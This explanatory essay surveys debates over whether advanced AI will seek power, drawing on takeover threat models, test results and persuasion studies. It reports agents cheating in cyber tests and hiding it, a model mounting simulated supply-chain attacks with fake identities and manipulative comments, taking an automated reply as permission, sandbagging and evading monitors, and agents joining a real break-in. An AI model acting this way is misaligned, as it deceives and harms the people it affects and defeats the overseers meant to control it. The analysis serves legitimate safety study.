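In an online discussion of the essay, one reader sharpened Amodei's position by comparing two kinds of programming agent. A consequentialist agent asks which actions would most raise the chance that the software gets written, and notices that taking over the world is one of them. An agent with "shaped cognition" has habits and concerns that training instilled because they lead to good code, and it will care about gaining power only if training has taught it to. It may understand the argument for taking over the world and find no fault in it, yet go back to writing code, as a person might accept that an argument is valid without feeling moved by it.

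People act from habit and also by reasoning about consequences. Habit alone could not have taken anyone to the Moon. But the same reader pointed to research on expertise, in which experts in established fields mostly see the right move at once, while novices try to work everything out from its consequences and make more mistakes. The two ways of thinking also mix, since habit determines which plans a person considers.

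A critic in the discussion thought all this was irrelevant. The critic argued that instrumental convergence describes markets, biology and computer security well, and that today's AI systems are exceptions only because they are still weak. On this view, a system that never converged on seeking power would not be powerful enough for what people want from it. Even if someone built a system that was powerful enough without seeking power, someone else could build a stronger one that did seek power, with less effort. This last claim may be true, but it is about what people will choose to build rather than what training does to a model. The reader who had proposed shaped cognition admitted that the idea was not a strong enough argument to justify the risk of building human-level AI.

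Shaped cognition could also make an agent dangerous. In the earlier example, an agent could restore a service by using a password from a log file (95% chance of success) or by reporting the fault (60%). An agent trained to be reluctant to use other people's passwords would report the fault without comparing the odds. But developers shape habits by rewarding results. If training rewarded restoring the service and gave nothing for reporting the fault, the agent may have learned to use any password it finds. It would then take access out of habit, without planning to gain power.

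### Imitation and what might replace it

In his forum post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Amodei that today's language models are not ruthless by default. But he doesn't think they show what an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be like.

Byrnes begins with what such a system would have to do, for example found and run companies for years or invent new sciences. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so something has to explain how the system finds the right ones. He sees only two explanations that work in practice, consequentialism and imitation. In imitation, the system predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. He believes language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people in pre-training, and most people aren't ruthless.

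Byrnes says that consequentialist systems, by contrast, exploit every loophole, as anyone who built planning algorithms or reinforcement learning agents in the 2010s will remember. They turn harmless-sounding aims into alarming ones. If the programmers penalise lying, for example, the system learns to avoid getting caught.

He then says that if language models continue to rely mainly on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have written, and superintelligence will come from another kind of AI based on consequentialism. If someone does push language models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks they will do it by giving the models the full power of consequentialism. Either way, he expects the resulting AI to be ruthless unless researchers first learn how to prevent it.

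To show why imitation isn't enough, Byrnes imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world inside and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity went from the Stone Age to a modern economy without outside help, and he asks what it would take for the models to make similar progress. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. Byrnes argues that only selecting ideas by their results would work, and that over the centuries this would erase what the models had learned from people.

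One reader objected that companies now use much more reinforcement learning, so it is less certain that models still get most of their abilities from imitation. The reader also asked why a model couldn't imitate the process by which people invent things, including their social instincts. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person as he is today, and as he is after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the way he changes in between.

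Byrnes thinks that human inventiveness depends on consequentialism, and that most people still aren't ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts. A model might combine consequentialism with restraint in the same way, with pre-training supplying the restraint, but his two futures leave out this possibility. Another reader suggested that this could work because a planning system scores its own internal picture of the world, in which concepts such as obedience or keeping a promise could count for a lot. But the reader also warned that a long search may find plans that satisfy the system's concept of obedience without being obedient.

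The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the humanlike traits from pre-training survive as companies add more reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects them to fade. Amodei's evidence about personas shows that these traits exist, but not that they will last. Recent agents, which companies have trained heavily to get results, are a better test than the chatbots of a few years ago.

### Goals that come with the prompt

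The forum post *Two Tales of AI Takeover* grants that trained models will have goals in an everyday sense. Its example is a laboratory rat that has learned to walk three steps and press a lever for food. If someone moves the rat six steps away, it will probably walk six steps rather than three and paw the air, so it makes sense to describe the rat as trying to get food. Developers likewise train language models to work towards a goal and get around obstacles.

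The post casts doubt on a stronger assumption, which it calls Consequentialist Planning. This is the assumption that training gives a model preferences about the world that extend beyond the current training episode and stay the same across tasks, and that the model chooses its outputs because they best satisfy those preferences. Two well-known stories about AI takeover depend on this assumption, since a model without lasting preferences would have no reason to act as they describe. In one, deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training to protect a goal that it means to pursue later. In the other, a model comes to want reward itself and eventually takes over to secure its supply.

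The alternative is a model whose goals come from the prompt (the instructions it receives) rather than from its weights (the numbers that training sets). One user asks the model to make sure she gets to a meeting next Thursday, so it schedules the meeting and sets reminders. Another asks it to investigate a scientific question. The model plans well in both cases, and days ahead in the first, but it has no goal that carries over between them.

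Some researchers expect training to produce lasting goals because they think "achieve this" is simpler for a neural network to learn than "achieve this, but only within the present task". *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that a deceptive model has to learn everything the prompt-led model learns, plus a lasting goal and a way to judge when a takeover might succeed. None of these additions would improve its performance in training.

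Others point out that a model could have far more possible misaligned goals than aligned ones. The post borrows a parody of this argument, which concludes that image generators must secretly draw a llama and then erase it because so many possible generators do. Counting the possibilities is informative only if there is some independent reason to expect lasting goals at all. Yudkowsky claims that capable systems come to resemble utility maximisers. The post replies that one can always find some utility function that fits a system's behaviour after the fact, but this doesn't show that the system contains a fixed utility function and plans by it.

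These are good reasons not to assume that training by itself gives a model a hidden, lasting goal. They are less reassuring when people supply such a goal in the prompt, as a company does when it tells an agent to keep a service running for ten years. The post also leaves open what would happen if companies kept training models after deploying them, which might favour models that hold on to influence.

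### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

If better models were turning into single-minded planners, their failures should increasingly point in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. Four of the five researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

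error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. Suppose the right amount of storage for a service is 100 gigabytes. An agent that always sets it to 103 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. An agent that sets it to 97 half the time and 103 the other half averages 100, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9. Both agents have the same mean squared error, but only the first is always wrong in the same direction.

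Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction. They usually took at least 30 samples per question from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI risk. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the measure designed for probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

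In every setting, the models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions could have caused both the extra length and the incoherence, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent goal of staying running.

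Model size had a less consistent effect. The researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more scattered errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (scattered error), meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

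Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Part of their reasoning is that a language model is a dynamical system, which moves from state to state as it produces text, and that very few dynamical systems optimise anything. That is true of systems picked at random, but companies work hard to train models to succeed at tasks.

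A rise in the share of error due to variance also doesn't mean models are becoming more erratic. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and its successor has 1 of each. Error-incoherence has risen from 20% to 50%, but the successor is both steadier and more accurate. Bias doesn't always indicate a goal either, since a model with a false belief about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time without pursuing any goal.

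The tasks also matter because nearly all had a clear right answer, and the researchers believe that none rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because better models get closer to whatever the training rewards. The dispute about power-seeking is largely about such cases, for example an agent that earns its reward by cheating.

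More recent agents also remain effective for much longer than a general drift into incoherence would suggest. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute told agents to gain control of part of a simulated company network, without further guidance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours. The agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. The test measured hacking skill, not overreach, but a model whose errors simply accumulated with every step could not have passed it. An agent that checks its results and tries again is correcting its errors. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance, and they expect other kinds of error correction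 to help as well.

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and checked how well a single utility function could explain the choices. Larger models had more coherent preferences. This result and that of *The Hot Mess of AI* can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the studies measure different things. A student may rank possible careers in the same order every time someone asks and still make scattered mistakes in an exam. Mazeika and colleagues' result supports Yudkowsky's expectation that preferences become more consistent as systems improve, but it doesn't show that a model will act to bring about the outcome it ranks highest, which is what matters for power.

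### Overreach in tests

Tests of overreach are more relevant because they show whether an agent given a goal will take a forbidden route to it. In July 2026, AISI published an analysis of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where cheating means acting outside the scope of the task. Every model it checked had tried to cheat, although AISI had not prompted any of them to do so. The models did not reliably admit it when asked.

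According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's models cheated less, at 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. If AISI ran all three OpenAI models about the same number of times, chance alone could explain the differences between their rates.

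Cheating also makes capability harder to measure, because a model may appear to have solved a problem that it bypassed. In June 2026, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol distorted METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete.

AISI ran a more elaborate test, with less comforting results, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It placed the model in a simulation with no connection to the real internet, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

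According to *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, AISI first gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attacks. Astra then proposed an attack on a third-party program, wrote the malicious code and invented identities under which to submit it. It contributed harmless changes to build trust and posted supportive comments from other fake accounts until the reviewer approved the code. It sometimes defended its actions by saying that the attack was not dangerous or that nobody had forbidden it.

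According to Help Net Security, AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the test to a short list of local components. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It had often asked for permission first, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

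Training seems to have given Astra a habit of asking for permission that its predecessors lacked, which fits the idea of shaped cognition. But the habit did little to restrain Astra when the answer was vague. A clear refusal might have restrained it more, but the results don't show whether it would have.

The increase from 0% to 6.3% to 29.2% partly reflects skill, because AISI's percentages count only completed attacks and exclude failed attempts by less skilled models. But AISI also found that Astra carried out various unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, which suggests that it was more willing as well as more able. The figures are weak evidence about ordinary work, where most tasks don't begin with a list of failed attempts and the model's usual safeguards are on.

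OpenAI's own tests point in the opposite direction. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also built a "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to exceed its scope when its task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48.2% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

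| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in AISI's cybersecurity tests | 14.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% | not reported |
| Completed out-of-scope attack in AISI's simulation | not reported | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Exceeding scope in OpenAI's honeypot | not reported | not reported | 48.2% | 0.0% |

Depending on which row of the table one reads, overreach looks steady, rising fast or solved. The last two rows may differ because OpenAI built its honeypot after the Hugging Face break-in, so it knew what kind of behaviour it wanted to remove. The company says its improvements to alignment include changes to how it grades models during reinforcement learning. If these changes removed the familiar form of overreach and left a less familiar one, the pattern would fit the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy. But the tests differ in so many ways that something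 as simple as the wording of the tasks could explain the contrast. AISI says that past incidents are useful for designing tests, but that finding failures which no earlier model has shown remains "an urgent and open technical question".

Amodei and Yudkowsky can both find support in this evidence. The honeypot result and the differences between companies suggest that training can change how often a model overreaches, so the behaviour doesn't follow from capability alone. But OpenAI presumably tried to prevent overreach in Astra, and the model still deceived simulated people to finish a task.

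### When a model can tell it is being tested

All of these results depend on the assumption that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, undermines that assumption. AISI calls it the main limitation of its Astra simulation, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show.

Models can work out a good deal about the environment they are running in. In an April 2026 blog post, AISI describes placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and taking some measures to hide its surroundings. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

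A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. Suppose a model would overreach in 10% of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will show a rate of 2%. Another model might never overreach when it believes real people are involved, but attack freely in simulations because it treats them as games. It will behave much worse in tests than in real use. Unless the testers know what a model believed during a test, its score is therefore weak evidence of how restrained or dangerous it is.

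Models also cannot always tell tests from reality, so a model that attacks only what it believes to be simulated can still do real harm. Anthropic says that in the incidents it investigated in 2026, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In a separate incident during AISI's testing, the institute was unsure how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

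Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, gives researchers only limited help in determining whether it pursues outcomes. AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra writes shorter and more compressed reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves monitors less to examine. In adversarial tests, Astra could also deliberately underperform and evade monitors built to detect this. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in how well models can be monitored without new ways to check that a model is aligned.

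### Whose goal is it?

An agent that breaks rules to finish its assigned task differs from one that breaks them for a goal of its own. Suppose the company with 1,000 machines tells an agent to restore a service, and the agent uses a password it wasn't supposed to have. The company set the goal, and the agent loses its reason to use the password once the service is running. Now suppose the company tells an agent to install routine updates, and the agent collects passwords it doesn't need and hides copies for later. The agent's reason for doing this can't come from the task, and it would remain after the updates were installed.

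Almost all the evidence from these tests is of the first kind. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, AISI attributed the behaviour in its July incident to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective. Astra's simulated attacks also began with an assigned task. None of this evidence shows that the model carries a preference from one task to the next. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* expresses doubt that training will produce such a preference.

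Convergent consequentialism's claim about restrictions doesn't depend on such a preference. Astra was gaining influence over people as a means to an outcome when it created false identities and argued against accurate security reviews. The wider claim is that systems will go on to gather resources and resist shutdown across many tasks. That would require a lasting goal or a very long assignment, and these tests included neither.

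A software maintainer who approves malicious code suffers the same harm whether the agent had ambitions or was only trying to pass a test. But the maintainer in AISI's simulation was also simulated, so the 29.2% measures how often Astra completed an attack there, not how often one would succeed against real defenders.

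## Whether greater skill is enough to gain power

A system that seeks power has to take it from the people and institutions that hold it, or persuade them to hand it over. The case for convergent consequentialism assumes that a sufficiently skilled system could do this. Sceptics reply that skill matters less than clever people tend to think, because most power depends on whom other people are willing to obey.

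### Authority, trust and steam engines

People often define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Someone suggested to him that it would also make Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. But nobody who worries about superintelligence is picturing a more extreme Trump. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, Patel notes that "the physicists are not running the world" and suspects that such skill is even less correlated with extreme power than height is.

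Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning by design. Outside games, he argues, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump, for example, is powerful because the US government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Patel accepts that an AI system could seek power and even have a politician's skills and drives, but he doubts that training models to be good at coding and other valuable tasks brings them much closer to having power.

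Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by arguing that human power has grown through technology rather than biology. They think people will gain power from AI as they did from earlier tools, and that a machine's score on an intelligence scale is a poor guide to who ends up in control.

Intelligence seems to matter more for groups than for individuals, which complicates the argument. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick gained little power from his talent, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, rather than a single AI system to outthink the world.

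An AI model can be a group, however, because a company with enough computers can run thousands of copies of it. Together, those copies look more like Britain than like Trevithick. One reader of Patel's essay argued that they could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, without needing a leader to bring those talents together. The reader assumed that the copies would share a goal, which is doubtful if a model's goals come mainly from its prompt. Patel's automated firms would also have owners, and the firms' power would begin as access granted to them.

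### Mozart and the tree shrew

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can place different species on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project answers with a half-joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same kind of argument to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on how one measures size, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, it may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about either without knowing this.

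The comparison shows that a large enough gap in intelligence matters, even if nobody can measure it precisely, but it explains less about how the gap turns into power. Mozart depended on patrons and employers who were far less talented than he was. People can clear a forest, killing the shrews in it, because they have saws, roads and a timber trade, which took many generations to develop. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about technology. But an AI system would not have to start from nothing, because the tools already exist and it can already use the languages in which people give each other orders.

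The AI Futures Project also sees no reason for ability to stop at the human level. The most skilled person in a village is usually less skilled than the best in a city, who is less skilled than the best in the world. Treating the best human performance so far as the limit would be like learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. One reader objected that human records improve by smaller and smaller amounts, so they hardly suggest runaway growth in ability.

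The group also argues that even if AIs could never be more talented than the brightest humans, people would still face minds as able as Einstein, Mozart and Machiavelli that ran many times faster and could be copied at will. This answers Patel better than the tree shrew example does, because it concerns numbers and speed, which do help groups to gain power.

### Two predictions from 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor made part of this disagreement testable. In a passage of their April 2025 essay that the AI Futures Project quotes, they predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly against teams of people, and especially if those teams had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

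"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. It argues that trained people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error, the part of an outcome that nobody can predict because it depends on chance. Chess is different because human limitations leave a machine a lot of room to do better.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of whom work at AISI, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether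 they were talking to a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The persuaders also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

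| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence.

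These results don't meet the terms of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Agreeing with a policy is not an action and need not be against anyone's interest. A donation is an action that costs the donor money, but few people would call giving 21 pence to a children's charity the kind of self-harm Narayanan and Kapoor meant. The human persuaders also worked alone and without automated tools during the conversations, and the software prevented them from pasting in prepared text.

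The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI systems should not have beaten world-class debaters by four points or more. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The study therefore gives little evidence that AI systems choose better arguments than experts do. The systems present more arguments, and outside an experiment they are not held to human length and speed.

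Persuasion on this scale may not last long enough to build the kind of authority Patel describes, since a president's authority depends on beliefs that people hold for years. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. An agent trying to get a password, however, needs the administrator to agree with it for only a few minutes.

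An AI system also has to reach people before it can persuade them, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms can require users to verify who they are. They suggest that persuasive AI could concentrate influence among people who can afford the best systems, or among the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. But they think it could also spread influence by helping small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

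### Forecasting

Forecasting matters for power because good plans depend on good predictions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026. Hundreds of entrants had estimated the chances of events over about four months. Other AI systems came second and fifth. One man in Texas built the winning system and said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

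The runner-up came from Mantic, a British start-up. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), Mantic's chief executive says the company gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election when the consensus was roughly 30%. De La Espriella won. This is the kind of question Narayanan and Kapoor meant, but one election isn't enough to tell which forecast was better, because outcomes with a 30% chance happen quite often.

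The cup as a whole doesn't meet their terms either. Its questions ranged well beyond geopolitics, to the price of oil and a hantavirus outbreak. The human entrants competed as individuals and were not necessarily the best in the world. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) considers such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests, although he works with a company that sells AI forecasts and now thinks AI is close to top human performance.

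*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports a stricter comparison, a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. The professionals were trained and worked as a team, as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction requires, and AI did not outperform them, so the prediction still stands as worded.

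Professional forecasters still outperform AI systems, but by a much smaller margin than before. In the second quarter of 2025, just after the claim was published, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. By spring 2026, they led by 1.25. Both accounts can explain this so far. If trained people are near the limit of what anyone can know, AI systems should catch up and then level off. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to keep improving, though it concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may be closer to its ceiling than most skills. The change between spring and summer was too small to show whether the improvement has stopped.

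The standard contests also leave out the forecasts most useful to a system that wants power, which are predictions of what would happen if it took each action it is considering. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

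Good forecasts can nevertheless be turned into resources. Hindustan Times reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. According to CNA, Aaron Rosenberg of Radical Ventures, which has invested in Mantic, said that hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager for Mantic's forecasts and that some companies and government agencies had already integrated its system. In these cases people own the accounts and decide how to use the predictions. They gain the money and trust first, and the AI system gains influence only as they come to rely on it.

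### Breaking into computers

Patel's argument does not apply to power gained by breaking into computers, which requires nobody's trust. A computer accepts a valid password from anyone, whether or not hundreds of millions of people consider that user legitimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor now treat computer intrusion as a special case, writing in their September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology that it has "unique properties" that allow agents to carry it out autonomously. One such property might be that intrusion takes place entirely in software, whereas making a biological weapon requires a laboratory and materials. Others might be that an agent can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and that a captured machine is a resource, because it can run programs and may hold credentials for other machines.

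Skill already helps a great deal in gaining power, at least in simulations. In the AISI test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra gained control of part of a simulated company network in 100% of the runs it completed. That rate excludes any runs it did not finish, and a real company could respond in ways the simulated one could not, such as calling the police or taking its business elsewhere.

Even so, a successful break-in doesn't automatically bring much power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most cybercriminals use surprisingly little technology, and that they are held back by the difficulty of making money from a break-in rather than the difficulty of breaking in. This is good evidence that technical skill alone has not been enough for human criminals. It may not carry over to an AI agent, which could use stolen computing power directly and would have less need to turn it into cash.

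They also compare possible future AI agents to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet in 1988 and disabled many of the machines it reached. The worm had enormous reach for its time but could use it only to spread further. An agent that spread as widely could also read what it found and decide what to do next.

People now exercise much institutional power through computers as well. An agent that took over a finance director's account could order payments, and staff might carry them out because they trusted the name on the message. The agent would then have stolen authority as well as access. But an institution, unlike a machine, can take authority back. A bank can freeze a payment, and colleagues can phone the director. Such access lasts only until somebody notices, unless the agent can also stop people from responding.

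Narayanan and Kapoor think it plausible, but not certain, that better agents will give attackers an advantage over defenders, and they want urgent investment in defence. The AI Futures Project objects that this won't help if the defenders' AI systems are misaligned too. In its scenario, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned system for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other.

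The disagreement is partly about how rare the special case is. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to identify particular risks from rogue agents, such as biological and military ones, and build defences against each. They reject the idea that the list of dangers is endless. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the list to grow as agents become more skilled. Cyberoffence has already joined it sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

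### When an agent talks its way in

Persuasion makes it harder to tell granted access from seized access. Suppose the agent that maintains 10 of a company's 1,000 machines asks an administrator for credentials to 90 more, and the administrator agrees. The company granted the access if the agent explained its request honestly and completely, but the agent seized it by deception if it invented a security emergency. The company's records would show the same approval either way.

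Many cases would fall between these two. For example, the agent might make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, most of them true, but leave out the one fact that would have changed the administrator's mind. A sensible test is whether the administrator would have agreed after seeing all the relevant facts and having time to think about them, but a company could rarely apply this test with confidence.

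Administrators can't be relied on to tell true claims from false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. The researchers warn that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it.

This weakens least privilege, a control that the deployment control account relies on, because limits on an agent's access can't protect a company if the agent can persuade the person who sets them. The company could require evidence from a source other than the agent before extending its credentials. It might also restrict the agent to short, slow messages when it requests access, since the same restriction removed AI's lead over the coached debaters. Nobody has yet shown that this would work when an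 agent is trying to persuade an administrator, and an AI limited to human speed can still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

Bales mentions a more gradual version, in which AI systems influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and want. People would still make all the decisions, and each new permission would look like access that people had granted.

### Whether people lose what AI systems gain

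Bales argues that people don't necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it, and that assuming they do confuses two kinds of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Illegitimate power over someone always comes at that person's expense, but gaining power-to need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients gain too.

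Instrumental convergence concerns power-to, since it is the claim that the means to achieve things are useful for most goals. The conclusion that people would be disempowered needs a further premise, that AI systems would use their abilities to control people or take resources that people need. An agent that rents 90 idle machines gains power without making anyone worse off, but if it took over 90 machines that a hospital depends on, it would harm the hospital even without giving anyone an order.

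Bales distinguishes several ways people could lose out. AI systems might dominate people by exercising illegitimate power over them. AI systems might also deprive people of the capacity to build decent lives, which he calls incapacitation. Or humanity might lose its say in the direction of civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement. One of these can happen without the others. For example, Bales imagines people living well on Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy, leaving humanity with no influence on most of what happens.

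Greater skill doesn't make all of these steadily more likely. A weak system can't control people, and a system far more capable than people might gain little by controlling them, because it might not need their labour and they might pose no threat to it. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. A system beyond that range could still do great harm, because it might take land, energy or materials that people need to live.

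Even within the range, force may not be the best way for an AI system to achieve its goals. People would probably retaliate, with help from any AI systems they still controlled, so the system might do better by trading with them. Nations often choose trade over force for the same reason. But trade can also create dependence, and Bales notes that a system could use economic pressure and manipulation to gain power over people without violence.

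The most extreme outcomes depend on what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales, unlike the bounded tasks discussed earlier. A system whose goal is to have as much money as possible forever may treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such goals.

He allows for one exception but does not pursue it. Many systems with modest goals, each taking a little, could together leave people without what they need. People could lose a great deal of power this way even if no single system were exceptionally skilled or wanted power for long.

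## What unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 showed

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, each with its own assignment, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and AISI also found that agents had overstepped during their tests. Most earlier evidence of overreach came from simulations. The Hugging Face break-in involved real defenders and real damage, so it is the closest thing so far to a natural test of the two accounts.

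### The break-in at Hugging Face

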